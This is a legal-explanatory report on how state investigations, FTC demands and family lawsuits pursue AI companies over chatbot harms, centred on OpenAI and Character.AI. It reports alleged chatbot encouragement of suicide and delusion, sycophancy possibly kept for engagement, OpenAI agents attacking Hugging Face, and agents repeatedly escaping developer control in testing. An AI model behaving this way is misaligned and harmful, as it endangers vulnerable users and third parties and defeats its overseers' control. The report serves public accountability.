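# Government investigations and private lawsuits as ways to hold AI companies accountable for safety failures

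## The three routes and the chatbot cases that test them

In the United States, three kinds of legal process can reach a company whose chatbot may have played a part in a death or another serious harm. A government can investigate the company and then sue it. Injured people, or the families of the dead, can sue it themselves. A regulator can enforce duties that lawmakers set in advance. Most of the action so far has come from states and families. They have pursued the same few companies since October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. By the autumn of 2026, complaints were arriving in batches. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new state lawsuits and five new private ones against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 13 and 14 October alone.

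### What accountability consists of

Holding AI companies accountable can mean anything from an apology to a prison sentence. The routes are easier to compare if we divide accountability into four parts: finding out what happened, judging it, repairing the harm, and changing future conduct.

Finding out means that someone outside the company sees the chat logs, test results and internal messages, most of which are on the company's servers. Judging means that a court or regulator decides whether the company broke a legal duty, so a newspaper exposé doesn't count. Repair mostly means money, since a court can't undo a child's death. Change means that the company builds or runs the product differently afterwards, because a court orders it to or because the next case would cost more than the fix.

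A company can face one of these without facing the others. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several lawsuits early in 2026 with plaintiffs who accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A settlement is an agreement that ends a case without a judgment, and private settlements are often confidential. The families may well have received money, but no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

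### Who starts each route, who pays and who gets the money

A government case usually begins with a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer and in most states an elected politician, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf even if nobody has complained. The attorney general can often send a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, before suing. If the evidence looks good enough, the state sues, most often under its consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and for civil penalties, which are set by statute, often per violation. The company pays these penalties to the government, and a bereaved family has no claim on them. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October asked for court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties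 and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Taxpayers normally fund both the investigation and the lawsuit. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a November 2026 case against OpenAI, lists nine lawyers on the state's staff and includes a note that the state owes no filing fee.

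A private lawsuit begins with the person who was hurt or, after a death, the family. They usually sue under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and in particular under product liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine brought such a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, the Raines argue that ChatGPT's design made it unsafe for ordinary consumers and for minors. If a case like this survives the company's first attempts to have it thrown out, it reaches discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. In American injury cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers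 usually cover the costs and take a percentage of whatever the client wins, so a family without savings can still sue a very rich company.

Advocacy groups now regularly organise these suits. Two of them filed seven cases against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025 (Tech Justice Law Project, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*, 2025). Some of the plaintiffs had lost a relative to suicide, and others had survived delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. Plaintiffs do not need to have used the product themselves. In September 2026, victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, brought 30 suits alleging that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents them.

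In the remaining route, lawmakers set out in advance what companies must do, and a regulator checks whether they comply and brings a case when they don't. The regulator need not wait for an injury, because failing to comply is itself the breach. Public money pays for the work (in some countries the regulated companies pay a levy), and the fines go to the treasury. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Rules specific to chatbots are newer. In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, humanlike personal conversation. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *AI companion bots* (2025), operators would need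 protocols to keep their chatbots out of conversations about suicidal ideation, and would have to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

In practice the routes overlap. An attorney general may enforce both a detailed privacy statute and a broad ban on deception. SB 243 also contains a private right of action, a clause that lets affected people sue under the statute themselves, so a family's lawsuit can include a claim that a company breached a duty the statute set in advance.

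### An investigation gives no remedy by itself

A state investigation is legally a way of gathering facts, though news of one can sound like a sanction. A subpoena can make a company produce documents, but it can't make the company compensate anyone or change its product. For that, the government needs the company's agreement or a court order, and it may instead drop the matter. The FTC's September 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies are even further from a remedy, because the agency issued them for a study and accused no one of wrongdoing.

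Character.AI shows how long states can investigate a company without securing binding restrictions. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after the 2024 lawsuit and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its platform, but when it went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. An injunction or a settlement with binding terms would have put the states in a stronger position.

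Investigations sometimes get results without a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional business. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced that his office had "secured concessions", including that safety would be a priority. His office got them through negotiation, though, and it had unusual leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities.

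Bonta's next investigation of OpenAI went differently. In July 2026, the company's experimental agents (AI systems that act on their own) carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that he sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the state had to sue just to finish its investigation.

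Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also opened an investigation of OpenAI, widened it to possible criminal charges, and filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. She wanted records on advertising, on how the company keeps users engaged and on how ChatGPT treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

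### Why chatbots became the test

Anyone can see an advertisement or a public post and object to it, but usually only the user and the company can read a chatbot's answers. The Raine case suggests how much can build up unseen. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that over several months Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. His parents allege that the company's software detected the danger and kept the conversation going. These counts are strong evidence, but they don't establish why he died, and causation is one of the hardest things for a family to prove.

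Many of the users are children. Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, and over 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, belong to people who registered as minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The true share could be higher, since a child can enter a false birth date. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that those under 18 need a parent's permission, but the states that sued in October allege that the company did too little to check. The presence of minors also partly explains why attorneys general of both parties have signed joint letters and court filings about children and chatbots.

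AI companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and they choose how much of what they find to publish. An outsider who doubts a safety claim has few ways to check it without a whistleblower or a legal demand. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents. That case is about cyberattacks, but a family suing over a chatbot faces the same problem when it asks what the company knew before release.

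OpenAI denies that it has been careless. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." OpenAI points to its break reminders and safeguards for teenagers, and says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

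### The companies

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which by the states' account has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Oregon added another child-safety suit in November 2026, according to Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.
- Character.AI, in law Character Technologies, Inc., runs a platform of chatbot "characters", some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Garcia sued Google alongside it.
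- xAI owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok. A coalition of attorneys general demanded in 2026 that it stop Grok from generating sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. That case was not about chatbots, but several of the claims against OpenAI resemble it closely.

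Character.AI is the only one of the four in bankruptcy. It filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It has since auctioned its assets, and the court will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

### Timeline

- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III.
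- 26 August 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the death of their son Adam.
- 11 September 2025: The FTC orders seven chatbot companies to answer questions for a study.
- 6 November 2025: Two advocacy groups file seven more suits against OpenAI in California.
- January 2026: News breaks that Character.AI is settling several of the suits against it.
- 1 June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman.
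- 12 June 2026: New York's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI for 42 states.
- 12 October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy.
- 14 October 2026: Eight states sue OpenAI, each in its own courts.
- 1 December 2026: Date of the Character.AI auction.

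## How governments compel AI companies to hand over information

A state attorney general or the FTC can demand OpenAI's internal messages before suing anyone, and before deciding what law the company may have broken, while a bereaved family has to sue first. This early access is probably the government's biggest advantage over private plaintiffs. Officials notice a problem, sometimes send a warning, issue a binding demand and then negotiate with the company's lawyers over how much it must produce. Occasionally the two sides go to court over the demand. Eventually, the officials close the inquiry, settle or sue.

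### What starts an investigation

A news report, many consumer complaints, a whistleblower or another party's lawsuit can be enough for officials to open an inquiry. When the FTC opened its study of companion chatbots in September 2025, Commissioner Mark Meador cited the death of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI 16 days earlier. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited reports that employees of chatbot companies might have warned their employers that they were doing too little to protect young users, according to The Washington Times (2025).

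The next step is often a warning letter. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a group of AI companies that included Meta, Google and OpenAI. Reuters had just revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," the attorneys general wrote. A company can legally ignore such a letter, but it will then find it harder to tell a judge that it didn't know about the risk, and some states set higher penalties for knowing violations. Signing doesn't commit an attorney general to further action, which may be why 44 signed the letter and only eight joined the lawsuits of 14 October 2026.

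Government agencies can compel a company to hand over information with a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena used to investigate possible civil violations. The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to get documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Before its staff can send one, the commissioners must pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands on the subject, and one commissioner must sign the demand.

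The FTC can investigate AI companies before the public knows about it, as it did in 2026. That summer, the agency opened an investigation into the risks that AI companies' technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation only on 30 September, after the New York Post broke the story. The FTC is also examining METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

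The FTC sent its formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that each is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, and it plans to make top executives testify. The marketing materials matter because the FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive conduct, and to show deception it has to compare what a company told its customers with what the company knew.

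### Negotiation, and the test in court

An initial demand is usually very broad, because investigators can't yet know which documents exist. The company's lawyers then propose narrowing it. They may offer to search the email of 20 employees instead of 200, or to hand over a sample of complaints. Investigators often agree, because they would otherwise have to read everything the company produced. Under the FTC's rules, a company must discuss the demand with agency staff before it can formally object.

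If the talks fail, the company can petition the FTC to limit or quash (cancel) the demand. But the FTC makes these petitions public, so filing one reveals the investigation to customers and investors. A company can also refuse to comply with a civil investigative demand. The FTC must then ask a federal judge to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks being held in contempt of court. State attorneys general usually seek these orders in their own state courts.

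A company that challenges a demand for information in court will usually lose, because of a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Morton Salt*. The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports to check that they had complied. Two of them refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition. The Court sided with the FTC, and Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being broken, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". He wrote that a court should enforce a demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

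Suppose the FTC asks OpenAI for records of how ChatGPT performed in tests of conversations about suicide. The agency can demand them because it has authority over deceptive claims, it has named a definite set of records, and the results bear on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were true. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI probably broke the law, or find an injured user. OpenAI can still argue that compliance would be too burdensome, but since *FTC v. Texaco*, a 1977 appeals court decision, a company has generally had to show that the work would seriously hinder its normal business, which is hard for a company of OpenAI's size.

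A family that sues must meet a much stricter standard than an attorney general who issues a subpoena. It must have suffered an injury that the law recognises. In federal court, its complaint must also contain enough facts to make its claim plausible, a standard that the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The family must usually file that complaint before it can get any of the company's documents through discovery. Some state courts require less. The Raines were able to write a detailed complaint from their son's chats alone. A family whose child had deleted the conversations would have much less evidence to use, whereas an attorney general could subpoena the company's records based on a newspaper article.

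States apply their own versions of the test. In New York, whose attorney general served the 2026 subpoena on OpenAI, the leading case is *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988). The state must show that it has authority to investigate, that the information it wants is relevant and that the investigation has some factual basis. The last requirement makes the test a little stricter than the one in *Morton Salt*, though published complaints about ChatGPT would very likely satisfy it.

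All of these demands have limits. Companies can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and courts have blocked some investigations as retaliation for protected speech. Companies can also respond poorly to valid demands. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The state could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but enforcement takes time, and the judge may only order the company to search again.

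### How an investigation ends

An investigation that finds something usually ends in a settlement or a lawsuit, and both are normally public. Investigators who find nothing or lose interest may not tell anyone.

The FTC's first investigation of OpenAI seems to have gone this way. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a leaked 20-page civil investigative demand in which the agency asked whether the company had broken consumer protection law. The agency asked about a software bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details that March, and about false and damaging statements ChatGPT had made about real people. Sam Altman complained about the leak and said OpenAI would cooperate.

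More than three years later, the FTC has not announced charges, a settlement or an end to the investigation. In July 2025, the White House called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to check whether they unduly burdened AI innovation. Outsiders can't tell whether the FTC cleared OpenAI, dropped the investigation because of the review or for another reason, or is still investigating.

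An agency can reverse a case even after it is final. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the FTC in December 2025 set aside a final order it had reached a year earlier with Rytr, a maker of AI writing software. The agency's new leadership thought the original complaint had unduly burdened innovation.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the law that created the FTC allows the agency to make companies answer questions for a study. The FTC used this power to send orders to seven companies on 11 September 2025. *Morton Salt* was partly about the same power, so the orders have solid legal backing. The FTC can enforce them in federal court, and the companies can petition to limit or quash them (DLA Piper, 2025).

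The FTC sent the orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to its announcement. These companies belong to six corporate groups, since Meta owns Instagram. The commissioners approved the orders by 3 votes to 0. President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners earlier in the year (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*), so the vote is little evidence of agreement between the parties.

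The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 numbered requests, most covering the period since January 2022. A company official had to swear to the answers. Three groups of questions relate most directly to safety.

- **Money and engagement.** Each company must report monthly revenue and profit for each chatbot product, with revenue broken down by users' age group. It must also explain any link it has drawn between revenue and the time people spend chatting, and produce its plans for making conversations longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors.
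- **Testing.** The FTC wants to know how each company tested its chatbots before release and monitored them afterwards. The companies must list every safety measure they considered, say whether they adopted it and explain why they rejected the others. They must also give the job title of whoever approved each release.
- **Minors.** The companies must describe how they check ages, which methods they rejected and why, and how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors. They must count the complaints suggesting that a user was under 13 or that a minor had come to harm.

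The FTC's request for rejected safeguards is useful because a company that says it takes safety seriously can usually point to a safeguard it built. The FTC also asked for all documents about safety concerns that employees or contractors had raised, the subject Holyoak had brought up. Answers to these two requests could show whether a company knew of a danger and what it would have taken to reduce it.

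Some of the other requests seem impossible to answer in full. The FTC asked for details of each chatbot response that a company had associated with a negative impact, and of each user message that broke the company's rules. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages from Adam Raine alone, so a complete answer covering hundreds of millions of users would presumably contain many millions of entries. The order invites companies to discuss narrowing the requests, and they almost certainly did. The companies had 45 days to respond, but they were evidently still sending data about nine months after the orders were issued. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that they were cooperating and that data was "already arriving".

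The order also puts everyone aged 25 or older in one category, even though the FTC's resolution authorising the study mentions "children and the elderly" as vulnerable groups. Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), objected to this in a letter to Ferguson. They described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. The committee asked the FTC to widen the study and brief its staff. If the FTC hasn't widened the study, it could finish its report without learning much about vulnerable older users.

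The FTC had not published any findings from the study by early December 2026. Ferguson said in June that he expected a report sometime in 2027, which would be fairly quick. He told MLex that these studies usually take about five years, and that he had kept the list of companies short to avoid describing an industry that no longer existed. The FTC published a staff report on AI partnerships and investments (FTC, 2025) about a year after ordering companies to provide information, but its study of social media and video streaming services took nearly four years.

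Legislators are already acting without the report. By June, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had specific rules on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. Ferguson hopes the report will help Congress and the states, which are otherwise working from individual tragedies and anecdotes. The report will probably help with amendments, but many of the first laws will be in force by the time it comes out.

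The study's role in enforcement is less clear. DLA Piper says that the FTC does not use companies' answers for law enforcement, though studies can inform the direction of later cases. Similarly, Ferguson says he wants to learn what consumers expect from chatbots so that the agency can judge whether companies' claims are false. FTC staff could use a study to work out which documents to ask for, then obtain them again with a civil investigative demand. The company would get little protection from having first answered for research purposes.

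In June, Ferguson told MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." Four months later his agency sent the civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time as possible preparation for a lawsuit. The demands show that the FTC can investigate first and study later when it considers a problem urgent enough, though it chose the slower approach of studying first for chatbots and children. Because the demands followed disclosures that AI agents had attacked outside websites, they don't show that Ferguson has changed his mind about companion chatbots.

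### The states' subpoena to OpenAI

On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of state attorneys general, days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported that the states wanted documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, "model sycophancy" and company policies (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*).

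Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, even when they are wrong or in danger. It belongs next to user retention on the list because, if flattery brings people back more often, the company has a commercial reason to leave it in. Internal documents may show whether anyone at OpenAI weighed that reason against the risk to a delusional or suicidal user. The states could use such evidence to argue that a known danger was part of the business model, though the documents might equally show staff trying to reduce the problem. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and pointed to its age prediction system, parental controls and ban on advertising aimed at children.

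Nobody has established how many states took part. eWeek and Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) both gave the number as 42. The Journal's quoted account refers only to "a coalition", as does Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Condon, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote of "several states" and asked a dozen attorneys general for details, but none had replied when his story appeared. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* relays a New York Times report that New York and Colorado were among the leaders. Stan's article also makes a small error in dating the Journal's story to Thursday, since the story describes a subpoena served on Friday. The figure of 42 may be right, but without a list of members or an official statement it remains unconfirmed.

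The number of states matters because a subpoena from 42 of them would suggest that they are working toward a national settlement. In a multistate investigation, the states can divide up the document review and negotiate together, and the company faces one set of demands instead of dozens. The states did this with Meta and eventually obtained an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. Each attorney general can still leave the group and sue alone.

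The coalition has apparently made no announcement since June, whether of a joint lawsuit, a settlement or the end of its investigation. OpenAI confirmed on 15 June that it was working with the attorneys general (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). In October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. It is unclear whether any of the eight belonged to the coalition or used documents from its subpoena. Neither New York nor Colorado was among them, so the joint investigation may well be continuing.

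### Should the files stay secret?

Most of what investigators collect never becomes public. Congress exempted material obtained through the FTC's civil investigative demands from the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on public access to government records. State attorneys general can generally keep their files confidential during an investigation, though the rules vary by state. In its chatbot study, the FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers of the eventual report may learn that some chatbots handled self-harm badly but not which ones. The FTC must normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential.

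There are good reasons to keep these investigations confidential. The files may contain trade secrets and chats in which people describe their illnesses or sex lives. Investigators also have to look into some companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong, and news of an investigation can hurt a company badly, especially one about to sell shares. A company that expects its documents to stay private will probably hand them over with less resistance. If every subpoena were public, a target could also work out what the investigators suspected and prepare its witnesses.

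Secrecy can keep people from learning about a product's dangers while they are still using it. If OpenAI's answers in 2025 showed that a particular safeguard failed in long conversations, the FTC's staff could know this for a year or more before any parent did. Bereaved families also gain little from the government's work because they can't simply ask to see its files, although they can sue the company and request many of the same documents in discovery. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the investigators. Leaks revealed both the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI and its 2026 investigation, and without them the public might not have known about either.

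The case for confidentiality is much stronger during an investigation than after it. Once the agency has decided not to sue, there are no witnesses left to influence, and it can remove trade secrets and personal details from a summary. The FTC already publishes letters explaining why it closed some investigations. A short public statement at the end of every major inquiry would at least show whether investigators cleared the company or let the inquiry lapse, though it might embarrass a company that was never charged. For now, investigators' findings reach the public most reliably through lawsuits. California disclosed in its November complaint that OpenAI had repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing.

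## How private lawsuits bring a company's conduct to light

A private suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs say what they think happened and which laws they think the company broke, before they have seen its files. The complaint is usually public. The company generally can't sue the plaintiffs for defamation over the allegations in it, and journalists can safely report them. Much of what the public knows about chatbots and suicide therefore comes from complaints, which give one side's account before anyone has tested it.

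The company then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents in discovery and question each other's witnesses under oath in depositions. Discovery can also begin before the judge rules. In California's state courts, for example, plaintiffs can request documents ten days after they serve the complaint. Fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches a trial.

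In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI on free speech grounds, as ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports. News that the case had settled came ten months before the trial was due, so Character.AI's executives never had to explain their decisions to a jury.

### What the Raines could publish on the first day

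Matthew and Maria Raine found their son's conversations with ChatGPT by searching his devices after he died. They write in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden forever if they had not looked. They could quote his messages at length, often with the date and time to the minute, without asking OpenAI for anything.

Besides giving totals for mentions of suicide, the complaint breaks down the 377 messages flagged for self-harm. OpenAI's software scored 181 of them at more than 50% confidence and 23 at more than 90%. The flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, when Adam died. The Raines argue that this trend could have shown OpenAI that the crisis was building. But the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. This suggests that the detector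 was bad, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's software recognised the danger that night.

The Raines attribute the scores to OpenAI's own systems but don't explain how the family got them before discovery. OpenAI lets outside developers run text and images through its Moderation API, the tool named in the complaint, so the family's lawyers may have scored the chats themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI's software could detect. Only the company's records can show whether the software raised an alert at the time and whether any employee saw it.

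### What they could not know

Adam's chats contain nothing about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model he used, so the Raines relied on press reports, former employees' public statements and OpenAI's publications. They allege that Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google announcement by a day, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week. They base the testing claim on "reports". They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They cite no internal emails, which could confirm or refute this.

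The defendants include ten employees and ten investors whose names the Raines didn't know when they sued. The Raines accuse these defendants of pushing for an early release and promise to name them once they learn their identities.

The Raines' case against OpenAI shows how much a plaintiff can infer from public documents. In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for a newer model, GPT-5, alongside GPT-4o's scores. According to the Raines, GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it. The inference is reasonable, and important if true, because Adam's conversations went on for months. But OpenAI published these results more than a year after it launched GPT-4o, and its test plans from the spring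 of 2024 would be much better evidence.

In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, the Raines allege that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm in the year before Adam's death. They could make that claim by comparing versions OpenAI had published. They need discovery to find out why OpenAI made the changes and whether anyone there objected.

### OpenAI's answer

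According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI published a blog post about users in distress on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged in the post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which supports part of the family's case.

OpenAI's formal answer, in November 2025, was much less conciliatory. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards and using it without a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The Raines' own complaint partly supports the last point, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Whether this history defeats their claim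 depends on the law of causation, but the quotation shows that chat logs can help the defence too.

OpenAI said that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. It cited the sensitivity of the material, which is a good reason, but outsiders have only the family's excerpts and the company's assurance that these are misleading without the rest.

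Companies can use discovery against families as well. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A company accused of causing a death will look for other causes and for people who knew the victim, and judges allow much of this. Families have to expect such requests when deciding whether to sue.

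### Coordination, and the wait for a trial

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in the seven suits organised by two advocacy groups asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raines' together. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case, and they expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT.

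Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, which by then covered 12 cases, on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all of them until a new judge took over. During the pause, neither side could ask a court to compel the other to produce documents, or argue further about whether the complaints were legally sound. The lawyers only had to keep discussing existing discovery disputes. The Raines had sued first and presumably opposed coordination because they didn't want to wait for everyone else.

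In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still choosing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. He appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines do not appear to have a trial date.

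Coordination greatly helps families who sue later, such as the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father, Charbel, says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Like the Raines, Charbel could count the words because he had the chats. He should also be able to use any OpenAI test records and internal messages that earlier plaintiffs obtain, instead of fighting for the same documents again. OpenAI benefits too, because it has to search its files and prepare its executives for questioning once instead of 33 times.

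OpenAI has also tried to use a state case to pause a federal one. Emily Lyons sued the company in federal court in December 2025 over a murder-suicide, and OpenAI argued that her case was too similar to one already in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve hers, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Both cases are proceeding.

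A criminal investigation can cause longer delays. Witnesses may refuse to answer questions in a civil case if the answers could incriminate them, and judges sometimes put the civil case on hold until the prosecutors finish. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal inquiry and then filed his civil suit against OpenAI without waiting for the inquiry to finish.

### Protective orders and sealed filings

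Documents that a company hands over in discovery do not automatically become public. Before handing them over, the company usually asks for a protective order, a court order that limits who can see the documents and what those people can do with them. Each side then marks its own sensitive documents as confidential, and the other side's lawyers and expert witnesses can read them but not publish them. Judges readily approve these orders because the lawyers would otherwise argue over every file.

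A protective order can also help plaintiffs get more evidence. Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed. In December 2025 she refused to reconsider because OpenAI hadn't shown that users would still be at risk with those details removed and a protective order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to a second group of plaintiffs. OpenAI objected to both orders in a brief that month (OpenAI, 2025), but the district judge upheld the disclosure in January 2026.

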